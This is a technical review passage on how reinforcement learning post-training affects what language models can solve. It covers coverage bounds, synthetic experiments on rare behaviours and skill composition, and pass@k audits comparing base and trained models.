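In the 20-feature example, someone still has to write the 21 functions. A language model produces functions by sampling, and the function that would settle a question may be as rare as the right answer. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separately counts the learner's reward queries, which measure data efficiency, and the responses it samples from the model, which set a lower limit on running time. The paper's coverage coefficient *C* is the largest ratio of π\*(*y* | *x*), the optimum derived above, to π_base(*y* | *x*).

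Data efficiency does not require coverage. For linear softmax models, an existing exploration method, XPO, gets within ε of the optimum using a number of rewards that grows as *d*²/ε², however small a probability the base model gives to good responses. Methods that only sample from the current policy and learn from the results can need a number of rewards proportional to *C*.

Running time does depend on coverage, and Foster and colleagues prove this with a single prompt. The base model almost always writes a worthless response and writes one hidden good response with probability of about 1/*C*. The learner may sample from the base model or from any reweighted version of it. A reweighting helps only if its *d* weights point close enough to an unknown direction, and with many dimensions a guess almost never does. Unless the learner asks for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses,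 the number of samples it needs is at least a constant times the smallest of

exp(β²*d*/2), exp(1/(2β)) and *C*

With β = 0.05 and *d* = 8,000, the first two quantities are both about 22,000. A coefficient of 10,000 is smaller, so it would set the limit, and the learner would need a number of samples proportional to 10,000 to find the hidden response.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the numbers of samples and rewards near these limits. It draws many responses from the base model but obtains a reward only for those whose features differ enough from the ones already tested. It then fits a linear reward model to the results and uses it to filter further samples. The number of rewards depends on *d* and not on *C*, while the number of samples grows in proportion to *C*. For the coding model, this would mean generating tens of thousands of revisions and testing only those that do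 something new. This saves much more work when a person reviews each function than when the verifier is a quick automated test.

### Checking one choice at a time

All of these coefficients treat a complete response as one action. Suppose a correct answer requires ten choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It writes the full answer about once in 10^10 samples. If a verifier can check each choice separately, the model can resample the first choice until it passes, keep it, and move on to the second. Each choice takes ten tries on average, so the full answer takes about 100.

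Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage as the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. This ratio can be at most 2 even when the ratio for a complete response of *H* tokens is at least 2^*H*, which is about 10^30 for 100 tokens. They give an algorithm whose running time grows as a power of the token-level ratio and of the number of rewards. It needs rewards only for complete responses, because it can restart the model from any partial response and estimate the value of each next step. But it requires the best policy to have a linear form at every token, which is a stronger assumption than SpannerSampling makes.

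When the reward comes only at the end and no such structure helps, training can still require exponentially many rewards. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study linear models in which each prompt has exactly one correct response of *N* tokens, with *k* options per token. If the base model gives that response probability α, training on pass/fail rewards for complete responses succeeds with a number of rewards roughly proportional to 1/α. If the base model does little better than guessing, 1/α is close to *k*^*N*. They prove that, in the worst case, any method of training on such rewards needs exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model's overall error.

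With a verdict after every token, the requirement falls and is at worst proportional to *N* × *k*. In the paper's simulation, success probabilities that started near zero stayed there when the reward came only at the end, but rose when every token received a verdict.

The saving comes from how much information the verifier provides. Specifying ten choices, each among ten options, takes 33 bits. In the example, a verdict on a complete answer provides at most about 3.5 billionths of a bit on average, while a verdict on a single choice provides up to 0.47 bits. A verifier that can judge every step nearly gives the answer, but few real verifiers can do this. For example, a test that runs a finished function against a hostile input gives no verdict on the function's first line.

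### When training makes coverage worse

The sampling bounds describe the base model, but reinforcement learning draws its later samples from a policy that keeps changing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that a policy can lose good coverage during training. They define coverage as the inverse of the probability of a response with the highest possible reward, averaged over prompts. They then study REINFORCE, which makes responses more likely in proportion to their rewards and is the basic algorithm behind GRPO.

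Suppose an unsafe function earns a reward of 0, a clumsy but safe one 0.9 and a clean one 1, and the model writes them 10%, 75% and 15% of the time. The average reward is 0.825. With exact gradients and a separate score for each response, one step of REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.056 for the clumsy function and 0.026 for the clean one, so the clumsy function's score rises more because the model writes it more often. After a small step, the average reward rises, but the share of clean functions falls slightly below 15%.

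In the construction Huang and colleagues use for their proof, this kind of decline continues until the best response is exponentially rare, even though the base model's coefficient was at most 6. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. Penalizing departures from the base model does not prevent the decline, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to keep the best response from becoming so rare.

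With pass/fail rewards on a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of a best response, so the two must rise together. In pipelines that grade revisions on a scale, the average reward can rise without making a best response more likely.

The paper's remedy is to reset the reference policy, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Each stage can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If every stage reaches its optimum, the gains multiply, so two stages with β = 0.2 give the same policy as one with β = 0.1. But a response with zero probability stays at zero after any number of resets.

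Like the positive results on exploration, the proof that resets work assumes a linear softmax model with fixed features. Training a real network also changes its features, and Foster and colleagues call extending the results to such models perhaps the most important problem they leave open. Controlled runs can measure how far real training carries over to actions a model has never tried. The lower bounds show only that hard problems exist, and writing a safe database query may not be one of them. Chen and colleagues add that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown, because their proof of necessity covers best-of-*N* but not training.

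## Controlled training runs in which the missing behaviour is known

Outsiders rarely know what is in a released model's training data, so it is hard to tell whether further training created a behaviour or strengthened one that was already there. Several research groups have therefore generated their own examples of artificial tasks and trained models on them. This way they know which behaviour is missing, or how rare it is, and can follow how training changes it. None of their experiments includes a critique step, so they test only the rest of the loop.

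### A key that stops working

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text games. In each game, one to three obstacles block the way out of a room, with two tools beside each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, has a key and a hammer. The key is the default tool and normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed can't tell whether the lock has changed or the key failed by chance.

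After *k* failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(*k*) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*)

π(*k*) is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the next attempt is the last, using the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π(*k*)) and using the hammer succeeds with probability π(*k*). The hammer is better once π(*k*) exceeds 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

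Each model learned from 9 million games, and the researchers controlled how often the player in those games switched in time. In some games the player switched with probability π(*k*). In the rest, the player kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to matter in the later training. By changing the mix, the researchers varied how often the player switched after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. The models switched about as often as the player did in their training games. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. A standard run had 102,400 attempts.

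The model learned the switch in 21 of the 30 runs where it was most common, but in none of the 90 runs where it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. In those 90 runs, training cut the model's already low probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. GRPO kept reinforcing the key because the key still wins most games.

The runs covered nine rules, each of which pairs an obstacle with its default tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. Runs with the same settings could learn all nine or none, so one failed run is weak evidence that the method can't work.

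In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The two-world argument doesn't rule this out, because a network that shares its parameters across rules can learn a general habit from successes on other rules, here trying the other tool after the default one fails. All 39 rules in the games follow this pattern, and the games the model learned from contained some timely switches. The model therefore lacked experience with one instance of a skill that had earned rewards on the other rules.

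### Counting successful groups

The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues computed the expected number before training:

*D* = sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*G*

Here *q* is the base model's chance of winning by a switch in one attempt at that group's problem, and *G* is the number of attempts in the group. They fitted a curve to 400 runs:

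chance of learning = 1 − exp(−exp(3.47 × log₁₀ *D* − 5.75))

About one run in ten succeeds when *D* is 10, half succeed when it is **35**, and nine in ten when it is 80.

Counting attempts gives worse predictions, because one success is enough to give a group a direction and a second adds little. Nine of 10 runs learned to switch when the researchers divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 or 16, but only one of 10 did with groups of 256. With groups that large, the attempts cover 400 problems, and the lock has changed in only about 20 of them, so at most about 20 groups could contain a winning switch. All 10 runs learned to switch when each of the 400 problems appeared eight times.

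The count also explains the failures at 1 in 232, where the standard budget provided too few successful groups. With four to eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, and the curve had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have an even chance of learning it.

Suppose the coding model writes a parameterised query once in 10,000 attempts on every problem, and the developer runs GRPO on 10,000 groups of 16. Each group has a 0.16% chance of containing a success, so *D* is about 16. On the fitted curve, such a run has a 19% chance of learning the behaviour. A 50% chance would take about 22,000 groups, and a 90% chance about 50,000 groups, or 800,000 attempts. The spread of successes across problems also matters. If the model instead succeeded half the time on one problem in 5,000 and never on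 the others, its overall success rate would still be 1 in 10,000, but only about 2 of the 10,000 groups would contain a success.

The threshold depends on the training recipe, so the 19% is not a forecast for a real coding model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated their tests with twelve other recipes. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. A strong penalty for drifting from the base model multiplied the requirement by about 1.5, as did dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which ordinary GRPO does. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference. A formula fitted to some of the recipes predicted the results of others that lay between them, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. For every recipe, the number of successful groups predicted learning better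 than the number of attempts or problems did.

With the number of groups fixed, showing each problem 32 or 64 times also raised the number of successful runs from 6 to 10 out of 10, because the model grew more likely to succeed on a problem as it practised it. Splitting a training budget into restarts lowered the odds of success. One long run learned to switch for 9 of 10 random seeds, while eight short runs from the base model produced a success for only 3 of 10. A run may make the behaviour more likely before it has learned it, and a restart loses that progress.

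### Combining two known skills

The missing behaviour in the puzzle world is a single choice, but many useful behaviours are new combinations of things a model can already do. A model may perform each part well without ever producing the combination.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately, from examples that hid the definition, so it had to remember what each name meant. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, *f*(*g*(*x*)), and rewarded only the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that did not appear in this second stage.

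After training on problems with at most two functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but left accuracy on three-function problems near zero, so the model needed to practise combining functions.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same with operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions did little to improve performance on sequences of them, while training on sequences also preserved or improved performance on the single operations. The gap was widest on a task that requires merging the results of separate branches. A model trained on the single steps performed them almost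 perfectly, but its accuracy on the full task fell to near zero as the inputs grew. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed on problems that needed both.

Practice at combining operations helps only if some attempts succeed. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. *F* moves the first digit to the end, and *G* adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. *F* turns 52817 into 28175, and *G* then turns that into 58175. Each problem requires two to four operations, including both *F* and *G*, and the verifier checks every intermediate string. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then ran the same GRPO procedure on each. The table gives the chance of solving a new problem in one attempt, before and after GRPO. "Mixed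 examples" are solved problems that contain both operations.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F*, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F*, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| *F* and *G* separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| *F* and *G*, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
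| *F* and *G*, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning *F* and *G* separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models did not improve when they were then trained with GRPO, but both improved substantially when they were trained on 100 mixed examples before GRPO.

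Gemma improved without mixed examples, and Qu found the likely reason in the training logs. Before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there would be a 64% chance of seeing no successes in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so the zero on the test set was a poor guide to whether GRPO would encounter any. Gemma also probably needed fewer successes than the puzzle-world models. At the same rate, an expected 35 successful groups would take about 750,000 attempts, or 5,000 in each of Qu's 150 updates. That is nearly ten times as many as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used per update.

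Qu calls the case in which a model has the parts and already produces some complete solutions "amplification", and expects ordinary reinforcement learning to work there. A model that has the parts but rarely or never combines them is "composition-limited", and may need examples of combinations, easier tasks or rewards for intermediate steps. A model that lacks a part is "acquisition-limited", and developers should teach it that part first. The boundaries depend on how many samples the training budget allows. Gemma looked composition-limited on the test problems, but its rare successes were enough for GRPO to work.

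Testing the parts one by one can also mislead. The models that learned *F* and then saw 300 mixed examples used *G* correctly in some full solutions, yet scored almost zero when Qu tested *G* alone. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a similar effect. Researchers who removed a basic skill from a model's training could restore it only through combined problems that contained the skill, not through practice on the skill alone. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring the parts improves on predictions based on how often the model produces complete solutions.

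### Why some models learn to combine and others do not

Yuan and colleagues' results seem to contradict Qu's, but the models in the two studies started with very different success rates. In both studies, the models knew the parts and had no training on the combinations. However, Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve a large share of the two-function problems when given many attempts. Combinations were therefore within its effective support, and reinforcement learning had successes to build on.

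Learning from successes on short combinations of functions enabled the model to solve some longer ones that the starting model would not have solved even with extra attempts. On five-function problems, the trained model's advantage over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar result with invented biographies. Their questions require a model to combine a memorised fact with one in its prompt, for example to name the occupation of a new editor's business partner. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned both skills separately correctly answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Training it with GRPO on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled these scores. Models that had learned only one of the skills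 gained much less.

Cheng and colleagues describe this as the creation of a new skill, because the starting model did not catch up even with 512 attempts per question. But the starting model already scored 24%, so GRPO had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. More surprisingly, models that had trained only on a small set of combined questions, and never on the separate skills, started from about the same scores and gained almost nothing from GRPO. Qu's mixed examples worked best for models that could already do both operations, so in both studies examples of a combination were a poor replacement for training on the parts.

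In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report results that are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. They used supervised training to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic problems in a number system with 11 symbols, then ran GRPO on chains of three to five such problems. GRPO did not improve accuracy on these chains, but it produced large gains when the supervised training had included chains of two problems.

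A lack of rewards cannot explain that failure, because there are only 11 possible answers and a random guess is right about 9% of the time. Another of their experiments suggests why rewards for lucky guesses don't help. Some problems ask for an unknown starting number, and the natural method is to work backwards from the result. A model that had learned only to work forwards solved 10.7% of the longer problems of this kind before GRPO and 11.0% afterwards, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When the supervised examples had shown both methods, GRPO raised accuracy across all the longer problems from 47% to 96%, mainly because the model learned which method suited which problem.

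**A correct answer helps only if the model reached it by a method worth repeating.** The count of successful groups therefore uses a *q* that includes only wins from the new behaviour. A developer who counts every response that passes the verifier could greatly overestimate the chance that training will work.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with Yuan and colleagues but do not resolve it. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that pretraining gave the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier study some general ability to combine steps, which the smaller model lacked or lost during supervised training.

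### Reaching problems the base model never solved

A model's successes on some problems can also teach it to solve others on which it had no success. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. They removed from training every puzzle requiring an expression of the form *A*/*B* + *C*, along with its extensions to four numbers. The starting model could write such expressions, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After GRPO on the remaining puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the missing forms correctly, first with three numbers and later with four.

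Even once a model had all four operations, some combinations of them remained much harder than others. To write *A*/(*B* − *C*/*D*), a model has to commit to dividing *A* before it has worked out the divisor. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, compared with 88% when it divided one pair of numbers by another pair.

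In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) started from problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. They pretrained a small model on an invented grammar for rewriting strings, in which each rule replaces a short string with a single symbol. The task was to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more tokens than that. At each of the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 16 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model found solutions at both levels within 16 attempts per problem.

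GRPO training did not include these two levels. The easiest problems, which fit within the token limit, made up 60% of the training set, and the rest exceeded the limit by one or two steps. The model first became better at applying single rules, then began to merge rules into shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", "bae" can go straight to "a". By reusing these shortcuts, the model fitted longer solutions into the limit.

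Whether shortcuts emerged depended on the pretraining data. Models that had rarely seen several reductions in a row developed far fewer shortcuts than other models, even though they had seen single reductions about as often. Counting complete solutions or listing known rules would not have revealed this difference.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried the idea on Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught the model to remove one circuit element at a time. It could then rarely solve problems too long for that method, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required. So the effect is not confined to tiny models, although it weakened quickly as the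 problems got harder.

### Copying successes and learning from failures

Instead of GRPO, many self-correction pipelines use rejection fine-tuning, which is plain fine-tuning on the outputs that pass. Yuan and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the same two-function problems. Rejection fine-tuning reached only 15% on new two-function problems, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems, compared with 27%.

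In the rewriting task, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then stalled, while GRPO kept improving. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts, but after rejection fine-tuning many of these shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. The verifier checked only the format and the final symbol, so a response could pass despite an invalid step. Rejection fine-tuning then trained the model on the whole response, including the invalid step.

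GRPO works against such mistakes because it compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, as in the earlier database example, and an invalid shortcut appears in one passing attempt and five failing ones. Those six attempts' advantages sum to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so GRPO tends to make the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on only the two passing attempts, so the model learns the shortcut from one of them.

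Pipelines that keep only passing revisions may therefore do worse than the GRPO results suggest, especially when they check only the final answer. A verifier that checked every step would remove much of this disadvantage by rejecting responses with invalid steps.

### What small models and synthetic tasks leave open

The models in these experiments range from 1.3 million to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks have parts defined by the researchers and answers that a program can check exactly. The parts of a natural task are less clear. Writing safe database code might depend on knowing the syntax of a parameterised query, on recognising hostile input, or on a habit of distrusting users, and there is no agreed way to test whether a model has all the parts. He et al. found preliminary evidence that training on single steps also transfers poorly in realistic tool-use tasks, but most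 of the other findings have not yet been tested on realistic tasks. It is also unclear whether 100 outside demonstrations would help as much on a natural task as they did with Qu's two operations.

The count of successful groups is also harder to obtain outside the puzzle world. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate very small success probabilities precisely because their games have a short list of valid actions at each step. For free-form text, a developer has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, which takes tens of thousands of attempts when the rate is one in 10,000. They also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining, but could not run the full experiment. The model's final version won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it gave replies that were not valid actions.

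The researchers chose which behaviours to make rare or leave out. Their experiments therefore show what happens when a model has learned the parts of a behaviour but not how to combine them, or succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, but not how often these situations occur in released models. Estimating that requires sampling released models many times before and after training.

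## Counting what released models can solve before and after training

Researchers audit a released model by drawing the same number of samples from it and from its base model on the same questions. They run every sample through a verifier and note which questions each model solves at least once. If only the released model solves a question, training may have enabled a new behaviour. If only the base model solves it, training may have made a correct answer too rare to sample.

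Averages can hide such changes. Wu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model and its base model 2,048 attempts at each of 50 typo-correction tasks. Each model solved 12 tasks, but only 10 were the same. Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Base models tend to write longer and less orderly answers, so a tight token limit cuts off more of their answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that this can create a false lead or hide a real one.

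### The base models that caught up

The dispute over these comparisons began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised that November). The paper compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. The questions covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, mostly with 128 to 1,024 attempts at each.

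The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

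Longer training widened the gap. Over 450 steps of GRPO, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

The base model did not always overtake the trained model within the numbers of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms. With 256 attempts per problem, three of the six trained versions were slightly ahead of the base model on new problems from the same source as the training problems, and all six were slightly ahead on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems.

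Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that every reasoning path the trained models use already exists in the base model. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, but the test covered only two problems. Because perplexity is an average, it can also be low when the base model is very unlikely to produce an essential step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

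### Sorting questions into gains and losses

The July 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' paper had the subtitle "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin". In the current revision it reads "May or May Not", and the main claims concern which questions each model solved within a stated number of attempts. Wu and colleagues put every question into one of four categories:

- Preservation: both models solve it.
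- Expansion: only the trained model solves it.
- Shrinkage: only the base model solves it.
- Out of support: neither model solves it.

The audit's main case is ProRL, a method for long GRPO runs that periodically resets the reference policy. Four of ProRL's eight developers also co-wrote the audit. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models had up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 on other questions. The 14-billion-parameter models had about half as many, and OLMo-2 had 256.

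| Trained model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, as they do for an earlier version of ProRL and for a vision model. The later version of ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. The earlier one gained 36 and lost 163, 12 fewer of each. Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain the later version's split, because noise would be as likely to produce a gain as a loss if the models before and after training were equally able.

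Supervised fine-tuning gave better coverage than DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepMath-103K dataset with each method, using worked solutions for the fine-tuning. The table shows how many questions each model solved within 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DAPO |
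|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 482 | 495 | 476 |
| Minerva | 272 | 172 | 182 | 150 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 528 | 552 | 492 |

With a single attempt per question, DAPO often scored higher than fine-tuning, for example 85% against 78% on MATH500. The two methods used the same dataset, but fine-tuning trained the model to copy solutions from an outside source, while DAPO used only the model's own attempts, marked right or wrong. The comparison therefore shows that this model could learn to solve more questions, but not that copying is a better way to learn from its own successes.

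### Where training reached new questions

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports that ProRL's developers believe prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Some of the strongest support comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 88% in one attempt, while the base model solved none. The base model solved 90% when given 4,096 attempts per puzzle. It solved only 41% with 1,024 attempts, so stopping there would have made ProRL seem able to solve many puzzles that the base model could not.

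ProRL's lead lasted longer on a box-moving task, where it was still ahead of the base model by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts. ProRL had learned the expected answer format from training on Reasoning Gym data, so Wu and colleagues loosened the answer matching to be fairer to the base model. On other puzzles, the base model ended up ahead. On questions about family relationships, ProRL led by 84% to 14% with one attempt but trailed by 88% to 100% with 1,024.

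Training may also expand the set of problems a model can solve using tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest kind needs two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. On 100 new questions of this kind, with 64 attempts at each, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. It did slightly worse than the base model with a single attempt per question and better only with more attempts, which is the reverse of the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results.

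These numbers are so small that, if training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the same two models each solved three that the other did not. Zhai and colleagues describe the new questions as beyond the base model however many attempts it gets, but they tested only 64 attempts.

They attribute the gain to reweighting: the trained model searches much as before but more often draws the right conclusion from what it finds. Reweighting can look like discovery when a task has many steps. If training raises the success rate of each of ten steps from 50% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 60%.

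After fine-tuning on demonstrations for the same 200 questions, the model could solve three new questions but could no longer solve seven that it had solved before. It also became more repetitive, averaging 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the base model. Evidently, a few hundred uniform demonstrations can narrow the range of what a model can do, even though the much larger DeepMath dataset widened it.

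Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, also found that variety matters. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to copies saved during training. On the copy saved after 4 billion of the planned 50 billion tokens, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on one worked solution per problem, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem, without reinforcement learning, gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO did.

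Bansal and colleagues infer that the earlier fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes the narrowing. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RLVR and still lost coverage. The number of attempts may explain the difference, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97% even though the base model could already solve it. Some of Bansal and colleagues' runs from the earliest copies also failed to improve, and they left those runs out of the reported results.

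### Benchmarks with little left to discover

A trained model can gain only the questions that its base model failed to solve. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ProRL's base model solved 2,563 of 3,404 questions, which left at most 841 for ProRL to gain. ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had not. This was a net loss in the number of questions solved, partly because there were far fewer to gain than to lose. On MATH500, the base model left only two of 500 problems unsolved.

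Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MATH-Beyond* from such failures. They started with 53,682 problems and kept a sample of those that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times. To rule out wrong answer keys, they required a stronger model to reproduce each reference answer. They then gave 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. For 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and for 41 of these, all 11 base models did. The problems are not especially hard for people, as their median difficulty is 4 out of 10 in GPT-5's ratings.

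Each trained model then faced the problems that its own base model had failed:

| Trained model | Main training method | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 6 of 115 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | Reinforcement learning | 9 of 115 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 115 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 21 of 99 |
| Qwen3-4B | Copying a stronger model's solutions | 66 of 112 |
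| Qwen3-8B | Copying a stronger model's solutions | 77 of 116 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the two methods' training setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Skywork's training encouraged more varied sampling, which may have helped it.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in a batch. The same model, with no further training, would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in a second batch. Sampling each base model again would show how much of a 5% to 10% gain comes from training.

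### From "did not expand" to "cannot expand"

Most of these audits found that reinforcement learning added little coverage and often reduced it. This does not establish a limit on what such training can do, for several reasons.

With a large sampling budget, a model can solve problems by lucky guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly hit any given answer within 8,192 attempts. Guessing also favours the base model, because its final answers vary more. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every budget up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that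 the base model overtook the same trained model on AIME problems when only the answer counted.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were guesses by reading responses to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME problems. Such judgements are difficult, though. One of the two base-model solutions they reproduce as correct uses the right formula but reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out.

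Base models also overtook trained ones in programming. Guessing is a poor explanation for that result because a solution has to pass every test, so at least some of the loss in what models can solve after training is real.

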